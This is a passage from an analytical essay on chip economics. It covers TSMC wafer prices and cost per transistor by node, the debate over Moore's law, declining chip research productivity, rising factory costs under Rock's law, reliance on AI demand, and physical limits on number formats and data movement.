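A whole chip therefore shrinks less than its logic. TSMC's "chip density" figure assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals. If logic becomes 1.2 times as dense and everything else 1.1 times, the same design needs 0.5/1.2 + 0.5/1.1 = 0.87 of its former area. Its density is then 1.15 times as high, which matches TSMC's figure for 2 nm. Chips with more memory gain less. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* estimated that a design with 70% SRAM would shrink by at most 26% in the move to 3 nm, despite a much larger gain in logic density.

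### What a transistor costs at each node

Chipmakers print their circuits on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Ignoring defects and waste at the edges,

cost per transistor = wafer price / (wafer area × density)

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so every price here is an outside estimate or a report from suppliers. The best available prices for 7 nm and 5 nm are modelled ones from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*. For 3 nm, Epoch AI estimates $20,000, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. The 28 nm and 16 nm prices, and the 28 nm density, come from a compilation by the website Live in the Future and are less reliable. The 1.4 nm price comes from TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025), which cites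 a Taiwanese newspaper.

| Node | Volume production | Logic transistors per mm² | Wafer price | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 15 million | $3,000 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 30 million | $4,600 | $2.17 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 91 million | $9,346 | $1.46 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138 million | $16,988 | $1.75 |
| 3 nm | 2022–2023 | 215 million | $20,000 | $1.32 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 258 million | $30,000 (reported) | $1.65 |
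| 1.4 nm | 2028 (planned) | 317 million | $45,000 (reported) | $2.01 |

By these figures, the cost of a transistor roughly halved between 2011 and 2018 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, which would make the newer nodes look slightly cheaper.

CSET calculated that a large chip would cost $233 at 7 nm and an equivalent one $238 at 5 nm. This assumes that 5 nm fits about 1.8 times as many transistors into the same area. Angstronomics measured a gain of only 1.52 times, which would raise the 5 nm cost by about 20%.

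Some people in the industry say transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm node. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that transistor cost had been flat since that node, according to Semiconductor Digest. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that costs have risen since 2011, Asterisk magazine reported in 2023.

The table shows a fall in cost per transistor because it counts only the densest logic and assumes that every transistor works. If half of a chip is logic and the other half does not shrink at all, moving from 5 nm to 3 nm raises density by only 22%. At Epoch AI's prices of $17,500 for 5 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm, the cost per transistor then falls by 6%, compared with 27% for logic alone.

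Large AI chips cost far more than the raw silicon in the table, because many of them have defects and their faster circuits take up more room. Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost per billion transistors rises from about $5.40 at 5 nm to roughly $11 at A16. He sells the full model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it, and he is more confident that costs are rising than he is in the exact amounts.

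### The sum for 2 nm

Transistors are cheaper at 2 nm than at 3 nm only if density rises by a larger percentage than the wafer price. If density rises 23% and a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, a 2 nm wafer must cost less than $24,600 for its transistors to be cheaper. If it costs $30,000, each transistor costs 22% more than at 3 nm.

But the 23% is probably too high. It matches the densities in Live in the Future's table, which also has the inflated value for 5 nm, while TSMC's roadmap lists that gain for 1.4 nm over 2 nm. TSMC's figures for 2 nm are 20% for logic and 15% for a mixed chip. With 15%, the break-even price drops to $23,000.

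Wafer prices are harder to establish. In October, EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) reported a rise of over 50%, from about $20,000 to at least $30,000 per wafer. A week later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cited supply-chain sources who agreed on roughly $30,000 for 2 nm but put 3 nm at $25,000 to $27,000, which makes the rise much smaller. PhoneArena, a phone news site, applied the 10% to 20% rise to the old $20,000 figure and got $22,000 to $24,000 for 2 nm, which the underlying report does not support.

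| 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor, density up 15% | Density up 20% | Density up 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% | +25% | +22% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | +4% | 0% | −2% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | −3% | −7% | −10% |
| $20,000 | $24,000 | +4% | 0% | −2% |
| $20,000 | $22,000 | −4% | −8% | −11% |

The best evidence on 3 nm favours the lower starting price. In *IEDM 2025*, Jones (2025), who models chip costs for TechInsights, calculated from TSMC's financial results that large customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000 for 3 nm. He expected 2 nm to cost less than $30,000 at high volume but gave no figure. If 3 nm cost $18,000, for example, 2 nm would have to cost less than $20,700 to make the transistors on a mixed chip cheaper. Cost per transistor therefore seems more likely to rise than to fall, though probably by less than 30%.

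Even with the most favourable combination in the table, costs had fallen by only 11% three years after 3 nm entered production. If they had halved every two years, they would have fallen by 65%.

Prices on existing nodes are rising too. TSMC plans to raise prices by 5% to 10% at the start of 2027 for nodes at 7 nm and below, and perhaps by up to 10% for nodes as old as 28 nm (Sims, *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*). By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of price increases. Some of the increase reflects scarce capacity and the market power of TSMC, which had 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. More competition or weaker demand could therefore lower prices without any technical advance.

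### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared Moore's law dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it "alive and well". Both had a commercial interest in the answer, since NVIDIA sells chip designs and Intel also runs factories. Gelsinger later conceded that transistor counts were doubling "closer to every 3 years".

G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights defended Moore's law for over 40 years, but in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) he argues that it is dead. In his view, the law was always about lower prices creating new demand, and it is dead because the cost of each square millimetre of wafer now rises faster than transistor density. He expects chipmakers to keep shrinking transistors, but to make chips more valuable instead of cheaper.

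Those who think the law survives usually mean a broader version of it. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, argues that larger packages and clever design can sustain a revised version for some time, and that economics will probably end it before physics does. This is reasonable if the law is about how many transistors a system can contain. But a forecast that assumes a fixed budget will buy ever more computing depends on the cost version of the law, and Hutcheson has the better case on cost. His claim fits the reported 2 nm prices well. It fits 3 nm less well because density rose somewhat faster than the wafer price at that step.

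### How performance per dollar can still rise

NVIDIA's GPUs have kept getting faster per dollar even though transistors have barely become cheaper, mostly because NVIDIA has gotten more work out of each transistor. In 2023, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, broke down a 1,000-fold increase over ten years in the speed at which a single chip runs AI models. The Chip Letter reports that better manufacturing processes contributed a factor of only 2.5. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of about 16, and the remaining factor of 25 came largely from more complex instructions, which do more arithmetic per command.

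A newer node can also be worth buying even if its transistors cost more. TSMC's improved 2 nm process runs 18% faster than 3 nm at the same power, or uses 36% less power at the same speed. If a transistor costs 30% more but works 18% faster, the silicon cost per operation rises by only 10%. Savings on electricity can outweigh that increase, especially for a data centre that can't get any more power.

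Silicon is a small part of an AI chip's price. CSET's large 5 nm chip costs $238 from the factory, while an H100 sells for close to $30,000. Even if size and defects made the H100's silicon three times as expensive as CSET's chip, it would be under 3% of the price. A 30% increase in that cost would add about $200. Memory, packaging, design costs and profit account for far more of the price, so NVIDIA's prices could fall substantially while wafers became more expensive.

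But that reserve is limited. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at about 75 per cent, so the direct cost of making and supplying one is about a quarter of its price. Selling GPUs at that cost would give buyers roughly four times as much computing per dollar, a one-time gain of two doublings, or about four years of progress at the recent rate.

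## Does chip research yield less than it used to? Eroom's law

Transistors are barely getting cheaper, so further gains in price-performance have to come mostly from research and engineering. That research has become much less productive. By the best-known estimate, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This resembles Eroom's law in medicine.

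### The original law is about drugs

In 2012, Scannell and colleagues compared the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year with the drug industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They found that the number of drugs approved per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall by 2010. Annual approvals did not decline, so the fall came from higher spending.

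They proposed four main causes. New drugs must improve on a growing stock of effective older ones, regulators have become more cautious, companies tend to respond to problems by spending more, and researchers overrate laboratory methods that test huge numbers of compounds. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, considers the older drugs the most important cause. Once a patent expires, a drug works as well as before at around a tenth of the price, so companies turn to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For those diseases, laboratory and animal tests poorly predict what will help patients, and testing more compounds does little to make up for that.

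The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals had been 20 to 30 a year and have since roughly doubled. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 for 2025. But half of the 2025 drugs treat rare diseases, so a typical new drug now has fewer potential patients.

Costs have kept rising too. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which follows large drug companies, puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%.

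Eroom's law applies to chips only by analogy, and most of its causes don't carry over. Engineers can measure directly whether a new transistor is smaller or faster, without years of trials on patients. Determining whether chip research has followed a similar course requires separate data.

### Counting chip researchers

The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They start from an identity:

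growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher produces. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep transistor counts doubling every two years forever, and 18 times as many researchers would make the counts grow 18 times as fast.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that growth followed Moore's law at a steady 35% a year from 1971 (compounded continuously, which equals 41% from one year to the next). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people that the money could have hired. It includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers as long as companies pay them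 less.

This "effective number of researchers" rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth, by assumption, stayed the same. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold. Spread over 43 years, the yearly fall is

ln 18 / 43 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Bloom and colleagues, using unrounded figures, report that research productivity falls 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so research effort has to double in the same time to keep Moore's law on schedule.

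The answer depends on which research is counted. Many chip companies also work on other things, so one estimate weights each company's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 years |
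| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 years |
| Broadest count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 years |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 years |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of one company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. A range of 8 to 26 is more reasonable.

Later figures suggest that the decline has continued. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* estimates that the research cost of developing a process node rises by close to 30% with each new node and will pass $8 billion at 0.7 nm. Meanwhile, logic density rose 56% from 5 nm to 3 nm but only 20% from 3 nm to 2 nm. If the 2 nm node cost 30% more to develop, each research dollar bought about two-thirds less density growth. This rough estimate leaves out the power savings at 2 nm.

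### Is the measure fair?

The most thorough criticism is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, so if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher became about 64,000 times as productive. A comment on Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* page similarly argues that after 25 doublings, it is hardly surprising that the next one takes more people than the first.

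In their reply, which the essay reprints, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They claim that exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. That is the claim that matters for forecasts based on doubling times, and the dispute over units doesn't affect it.

The essay's other main objection concerns the number of researchers. Guzey and colleagues start from the narrower eightfold estimate and halve it, assuming that much semiconductor research is now on products such as solar cells and sensors. They also assume that the most talented engineers left for software, which divides the number by another four, and that ageing companies make research twice as hard. Together these assumptions turn an 18-fold fall in productivity into a twofold rise.

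They offer this as a robustness test of the figure and acknowledge that constant productivity is implausible. Only the adjustment from 18 to 8 rests on data, and Bloom and colleagues had already made it. If talent has left and companies have become slower, the next doubling still costs more. The cause matters mainly because a company can hire better engineers or cut bureaucracy, but can't bring back discoveries it has already used.

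More seriously, the study measures output only in transistors per chip, which leaves out gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. Because it counts the cost of developing these features but not the resulting gains, it makes research look less productive than it was. A series on research effort per doubling of price-performance would be more useful here, but nobody has published one that is equally careful.

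A newer paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), questions the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It links US census records of companies to their patents from 1977 to 2021. Patents per research dollar rose over that period. A 10% increase in a company's research budget went with 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a company's patents and its later growth stayed about as strong, while other influences on growth weakened.

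These results cover the whole US economy and do little to change the conclusion about chips. Manufacturers produced most patents in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s. Among publicly listed companies, the source of Bloom and colleagues' chip data, patents per research dollar fell, although measures that adjust for patent quality rose. A patent is also only a step towards a better chip. If engineers file more patents while density grows more slowly, each doubling still takes more research.

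### What it costs to design a chip

Chip companies have to pay for design as well as manufacturing research. The most widely quoted estimates of design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). It estimates that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which is checking that the design works before manufacturing it (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). The component seller VBsemi lists costs for earlier nodes without giving a source, but they probably also come from IBS, because VBsemi's 2 nm figure is almost identical.

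| Node | Estimated design cost | Logic transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | $249 million | 91 million |
| 5 nm | $449 million | 138 million |
| 3 nm | $581 million | 215 million |
| 2 nm | $724 million | 258 million |

From 7 nm to 2 nm, the cost of designing a chip rose 2.9-fold and transistor density rose 2.8-fold. By these figures, the design cost per transistor on a chip of a given size has hardly changed.

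The dollar amounts are probably too high because they assume that a company designs everything from scratch, when most reuse old designs or license parts from others. IBS has also sharply cut its estimates in the past. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, IBS lowered its figure for the 16 nm generation from about $310 million to $106 million. A similar discount would reduce its 2018 estimate for 5 nm from $542 million to about $280 million.

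Spread over a million copies of a popular AI chip, the full $725 million design cost adds $725 to each, only about 2% of the price of an H100. But if a laboratory wanted only 10,000 chips made specially for simulating brains, the design would add $72,500 to each. High design costs therefore favour general-purpose chips that sell in large numbers, and anyone with an unusual task has to make do with them.

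### If research spending stopped growing

In both drug and chip research, a steady flow of results took exponentially growing effort, which doubled about every nine or ten years. But the drug industry got a roughly constant number of new medicines a year, while the chip industry got a constant percentage improvement, which compounds. People found new uses for better chips, and new buyers' money paid for more research.

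In the early 1960s, drug companies' profits were about twice their research spending, but now they spend more on research than they make in profit. Chipmakers came under similar financial pressure when their research spending was growing 12% a year, and they got through it by merging and sharing the work. TechInsights warns that they can't easily do so again, because so few companies still make leading-edge logic chips. Chipmakers also have to pay for increasingly expensive factories out of the same revenue.

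The figures from Bloom and colleagues allow a rough calculation of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. They suggest that productivity falls because of the progress already made, so it would fall more slowly once progress slowed. If the doubling time starts at two years, then after t years of constant effort it would be

D = 2 × (1 + 0.067 × t)

The doubling time would lengthen to four years after 15 years and to nearly 12 years after 73 years. Progress would continue but keep slowing. The table shows the same calculation for price-performance, assuming that research affects it in the same way as transistor counts.

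| Gain in computing for a fixed budget from the start of 2027 | By 2045 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort keeps growing, doubling time stays at 2 years | 500 times | 100 billion times |
| Constant effort, using the 8-fold estimate | 90 times | 50,000 times |
| Constant effort, using the 18-fold estimate | 60 times | 9,500 times |

Constant research effort would mean about three fewer doublings by 2045 and over 20 fewer by 2100. The emulation forecast therefore depends much more on whether chip research can keep expanding for the rest of the century.

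### Could AI make up the difference?

Better design software has saved a lot of work before. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* gives an industry estimate that a chip for portable devices cost about $40 million to design in 2011, and would have cost $7.7 billion without the software advances made between 1993 and 2009. Despite this 190-fold saving, total research effort rose throughout the period. The 18-fold increase in research effort came despite such savings, so AI would have to raise productivity faster than earlier tools did to stop that growth.

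Design tools were still falling behind chip complexity in May 2026. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that complexity grows about 50% a year and designers' productivity about 20%. At those rates, the work needed to design a leading chip grows 25% a year (1.5 / 1.2) and doubles about every three years. Experienced engineers are also scarce, and a third of the US chip workforce is over 55.

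Chip designers already use AI to compare layouts and settings. AI suits this task because a program can score each result for speed, power and area. Synopsys, one of the three main suppliers of design software, sells a tool called DSO.ai that does this. Wong and colleagues describe the work as faster with AI but give no figure for money saved. Trying more designs also requires more simulations, and the added computing offsets some of the saving in engineers' time.

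Verification and software offer larger savings. Verification takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects. Part of it consists of mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so an AI's mistakes are easier to catch. In the IBS estimate for 2 nm, software and verification make up $468 million of the $725 million total. If AI halved both, the total would fall by about a third. IBS assumed design without AI tools, so its estimate leaves out any savings companies have already made with them.

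A large gain across all chip research would matter far more. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive, that would offset about 34 years of the historical rise in research effort (ln 10 / 0.067). But design is easier to speed up than manufacturing research, which requires testing ideas on real wafers. A wafer takes three to four months to pass through a factory, so results would still be slow to arrive even if AI proposed better experiments.

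## Can the industry keep paying for its factories? Rock's law

After developing a new process node, a company has to build and equip a factory for it, and a large one now costs tens of billions of dollars. Under Rock's law, that cost would double every four years, or grow 19% a year. Since the late 1990s it has grown more slowly, but still faster than the industry's revenue. Only three companies now make the most advanced logic chips.

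### Where the rule comes from

Arthur Rock helped set up Intel and sat on its board. Moore, one of Intel's founders, credited the rule to him, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Most people apply it to whole factories, but *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies it to the price of the machines inside them. Intel's other founder, Robert Noyce, wrote in 1977 that economics was more likely than physics to limit miniaturisation (Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*).

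Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, called rising costs at least as big a problem as the technology. A typical piece of equipment had cost Intel about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Factories then under construction would cost over $2 billion each, and capital costs were rising far faster than revenue. Revenue also couldn't keep growing at its existing rate for long, because the chip industry would then make up 1% of the world economy by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of it by mid-century.

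Two years later Moore was less worried. In *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), an interview for Scientific American, he said that factory costs had not become the barrier people expected. Billion-dollar factories were common by then, although people had once thought that only a couple of companies could afford one. Intel had two that would cost over $2.5 billion each, and Moore saw no shortage of capital.

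### Why factories keep getting more expensive

Chipmakers build chips in layers. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine uses a patterned plate, called a mask, to project an image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Early chips of the type now in use needed five masks, but by 2003 they needed 25, according to Moore's *Keynote Transcript* (2003). Each extra layer takes more machine time.

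When features became too fine to print in one exposure, chipmakers began splitting a layer between two masks. A factory that does this must either process half as many wafers at that step or buy twice as many machines, as New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* explains. Lithography machines already account for the largest share of a factory's equipment costs.

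Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography avoids many of the extra exposures by using light with less than a tenth of the wavelength. But air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors shaped more precisely than the Hubble telescope's. In 2003, the prospect of a $50 million EUV machine seemed to mean that chips would stop getting denser, according to Laser Focus World's *Moore's Law thrives* (2003). A lithography machine now costs around $200 million, according to IET's *The price of independence*. The newest EUV machines, called high-NA, cost close to $400 million, and TSMC has reportedly put off using them because of the price.

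Larger wafers used to offset much of the increase, because a machine could process more chips in one pass. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes how each increase in wafer size sharply cut the cost of processing a given area of silicon. The last increase came around 2002, when chipmakers adopted 300 mm wafers. The industry expected to move to 450 mm wafers, with 2.25 times the area, about ten years later, but never did.

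Chipmakers also save money by reusing equipment from the previous node. Bajarin puts the reuse rate at 60% to 70% in the last major transition but says it is collapsing at the newest nodes. At 2 nm, TSMC changed the shape of the transistor so that its gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, and at A16 it will also move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. These changes make much of the older equipment unsuitable. Reuse continues between older nodes. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese investment weekly, reports that TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips.

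### Does the cost double every four years?

Lithography machines have followed the rule closely. Their price rose from $12,000 in 1968 to $200 million in the 2020s, which is 14 doublings in a little over 50 years, or about one every four years.

Factory costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law, under which they double every four years. In 2015 Samsung announced a plant that would cost about $14 billion. At the Rock's law rate, an equivalent plant would cost $94 billion in 2026 (14 × 2^(11/4)). Bajarin estimates that leading-edge capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion, less than a third of that $94 billion. He estimates about $16 billion for the same capacity at 5 nm, which entered production in 2020. From then until 2 nm production began in 2025, the cost grew at a rate that would double it every 5.5 to 6.2 years.

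Moore (1997) said in a speech, *Keynote Transcript*, that a factory for 10,000 wafers a week cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Proportionally, a factory for 50,000 wafers a month would have cost $2.3 billion to $2.9 billion, so the cost has risen about 11-fold in 29 years. If it had risen at Rock's rate, it would now be about $400 billion. Today's wafers also have 2.25 times the area, so the cost for a given area of silicon has risen only about fivefold, and part of that increase is inflation.

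| What the money bought | Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lithography machine | 1968–2020s | $12,000 | $200 million | 4 years |
| Intel's first facilities; a large Intel factory | 1968–1997 | $3 million | $2–2.5 billion | 3 years |
| Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month | 1997–2026 | $2.3–2.9 billion | $28–30 billion | 8 to 9 years |
| Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month | 2020–2025 | $16 billion | $28–30 billion | 6 years |

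The rule therefore described factories better before 1997 than it has since, although costs seem to be rising faster again at the latest nodes. The early comparison is rough because Intel's first $3 million paid for a small operation and the development of its first products. IET's article also wrongly gives Moore's figures of $12,000 and $12 million as the cost of a whole factory, when he was talking about single machines.

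Announced prices are a poor basis for comparing factories. One price may cover a finished plant and another only its first phase. Plants also differ in capacity and in whether they make memory or logic chips, and it can be hard to find out what a plant makes. The OECD found 11 logic nodes on the website of Samsung's contract chipmaking business, but only five in one industry database and eight in another.

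Company accounts would be better evidence than consultants' estimates, but TSMC reports only its total capital spending, not the cost per unit of capacity at each node. The six-year doubling time therefore depends on Bajarin's model. His figures are more useful than announced prices because they hold capacity constant.

### When rising costs do no harm

More expensive factories are harmless if revenue grows equally fast. Suppose that the industry earns R dollars a year and can spend a share s of it on leading-edge factories. If a factory costs F and each company needs a new one every T years, the number of companies that can stay at the leading edge is

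N = s × R × T / F

The number of companies the industry can support (N) stays the same if chip revenue (R) and factory costs (F) grow at the same rate. By Moore's 2003 figures, chip revenue grew 80-fold in 35 years, or about 13% a year. If factory costs had risen 19% a year, N would have halved about every 14 years.

Both rates have since fallen. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, world chip sales rose from about $137 billion in 1997 to about $790 billion in 2025, or 6.5% a year. Sales grew almost sixfold while the cost of a factory with the same wafer capacity grew 11-fold, so by this formula the industry can support about half as many leading-edge companies as in 1997.

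For buyers, the cost per transistor matters more than the cost of the factory. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued that the economics behind more expensive factories had lowered the cost per transistor, because density had risen much faster than the cost of processing a wafer.

That advantage has now disappeared. A plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month makes 3 million in five years. To pay for the factory in that time, each wafer has to cover about $5,300 of its cost at 5 nm and $9,700 at 2 nm. The 2 nm wafer holds about 1.9 times as many logic transistors, so the factory cost per transistor has hardly changed. If factory costs double every six years, a factory would cost 41% more by 2028, when 1.4 nm is due, but density will be only 23% higher. The factory cost per transistor would then be about 15% higher.

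Factory costs make up about a third of the reported $30,000 price of a 2 nm wafer, and about a third of the price increase since 5 nm. The rest is materials, labour, research and profit.

### Three companies left

By common industry counts, more than 20 companies made leading-edge logic chips in the early 2000s. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do, according to Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*, though Japan's Rapidus is trying to join them. The number has fallen much further than the formula alone would suggest, partly because many companies switched from making their own chips to ordering them from contract manufacturers. A contract manufacturer can keep expensive machines busy with orders from many customers and spread its research costs among them.

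TSMC dominates this business. Samsung, in second place, had only 6.8% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lapedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. But TSMC still has technical rivals. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's first.

TSMC (2026) reported capital spending of $15.7 billion for the second quarter. In July it raised its budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70% to 80% for leading-edge processes (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*). At Bajarin's cost per wafer, that share would pay for new capacity of roughly 70,000 to 90,000 wafers a month.

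TSMC can afford this because its sales are growing fast. It expects revenue to rise 44% in 2026, and its gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reported that capital spending has been about 30% of revenue over the past three years.

That share may now be rising. TSMC spent $40.64 billion in the first three quarters, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積今年資本支出不變* (聯合新聞網, 2026). To meet its budget, it would have to spend 36% to 44% of its expected fourth-quarter revenue.

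TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past. Goldman Sachs expects it to spend $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026). Much of the increase in spending pays for more factories, so it doesn't show that the cost of each factory has risen as much.

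### Dependence on AI buyers

Since about 2023, demand for AI has changed which chips are worth making. Transistors are no cheaper, but AI companies will pay for a new node if it lets a data centre earn more from the electricity it has. Bajarin calls AI the first market large and urgent enough to absorb the higher cost. He thinks work on new nodes might have paused or slowed drastically without it.

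High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones made up only 22%, according to w.media's *TSMC raises 2026 capital budget to US$ 64 billion as HPC demand* (2026).

This demand has probably secured funding for the next few nodes. TSMC plans to spend considerably more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and its management says long-term customer commitments justify the investment. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, says customers are more actively involved with the 1.4 nm node than they were with 2 nm.

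But it also makes new nodes depend on one group of buyers. Morningstar (2026) links TSMC's July budget increase to the large cloud companies' higher spending plans for 2027. Wei says phones do not need the new power wiring in A16, TSMC's node for AI chips. If AI companies cut their orders, A16 would have few other customers.

Shanghai Metals Market notes growing concern about the long-term build-out of AI data centres. Wei says TSMC considers cloud companies' finances and electricity supply when it plans capacity, and still sees more demand than it can meet.

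A slump in AI spending could make computing cheaper at first. Moore described in 1997 how memory makers, having already paid for their factories, kept them running when demand fell and sold chips for whatever they could get. Memory prices fell 80% in a year. Chipmakers have usually kept developing new products through recessions, but Moore doubted they could in a long one. A short slump might therefore bring affordable AGI or emulation closer, while a long one would delay the nodes that later progress depends on.

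### Factory costs in 2045 and 2100

The cost of a leading-edge factory matters much more for the 2100 forecast than for the 2045 one. The table starts from a 2026 cost of $29 billion for a factory with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, or about 4% of annual world chip sales. It assumes that those sales keep growing 6.5% a year.

| Doubling time of factory cost | Cost in 2045 | Share of that year's chip sales | Cost in 2100 | Share of that year's chip sales |
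|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Rock's law) | $780 billion | 28% | $11,000 trillion | over 100 times total sales |
| 6 years (since 2020) | $260 billion | 9% | $150 trillion | 1.7 times total sales |
| 8.5 years (since 1997) | $140 billion | 5% | $12 trillion | 14% |

If factory costs keep growing at the recent rate, the industry could still pay for a few leading-edge factories in 2045, though perhaps only one or two companies would have them. By 2100, a single factory would cost more than the whole industry earned in a year. To avoid that, factory costs would have to grow more slowly, as they did between 1997 and 2020, or chip sales would have to grow faster.

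Chipmakers would probably respond by introducing new nodes less often, giving each factory longer to pay for itself. In 2003 Moore expected progress to slow gradually in this way rather than stop suddenly. Older factories also become cheaper to run once their owners have written off the equipment, as TSMC expects to do at 3 nm in late 2026. Chips could then keep getting cheaper for some years without a new node, but only if competition forced manufacturers to pass on the savings.

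## How much further can chips improve before physical limits stop them?

Physics limits what a chip can do, even if the industry can always pay for research and factories. These limits matter little for a forecast about 2030 but a great deal for one about 2100, because if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years until then, computing would become 100 billion times cheaper. The nearest limits, on number formats and on moving data, already affect chips on sale. The most distant one, Landauer's limit, comes from thermodynamics.

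### Number formats have almost run out

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, yet AI models can use such numbers with little loss of accuracy. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, from 8 bits to 4 changed its test scores by only a point or two, with one score rising from 89 to 91. Training a large model was 1.9 times as fast, and peak speed when running models tripled. But small details of the format matter at this precision. A model trained with a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more text to reach the same quality.

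Chipmakers can halve the number of bits used to store each number only twice more before reaching one bit. If each halving doubled the speed and models still worked, chips would become four times faster, which is about four years of progress at the recent rate.

### Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from Epoch AI, compares the energy that different operations use in modern chips, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). CMOS is the standard type of transistor circuit.

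| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 0.15 picojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | about 5 picojoules |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 picojoules |

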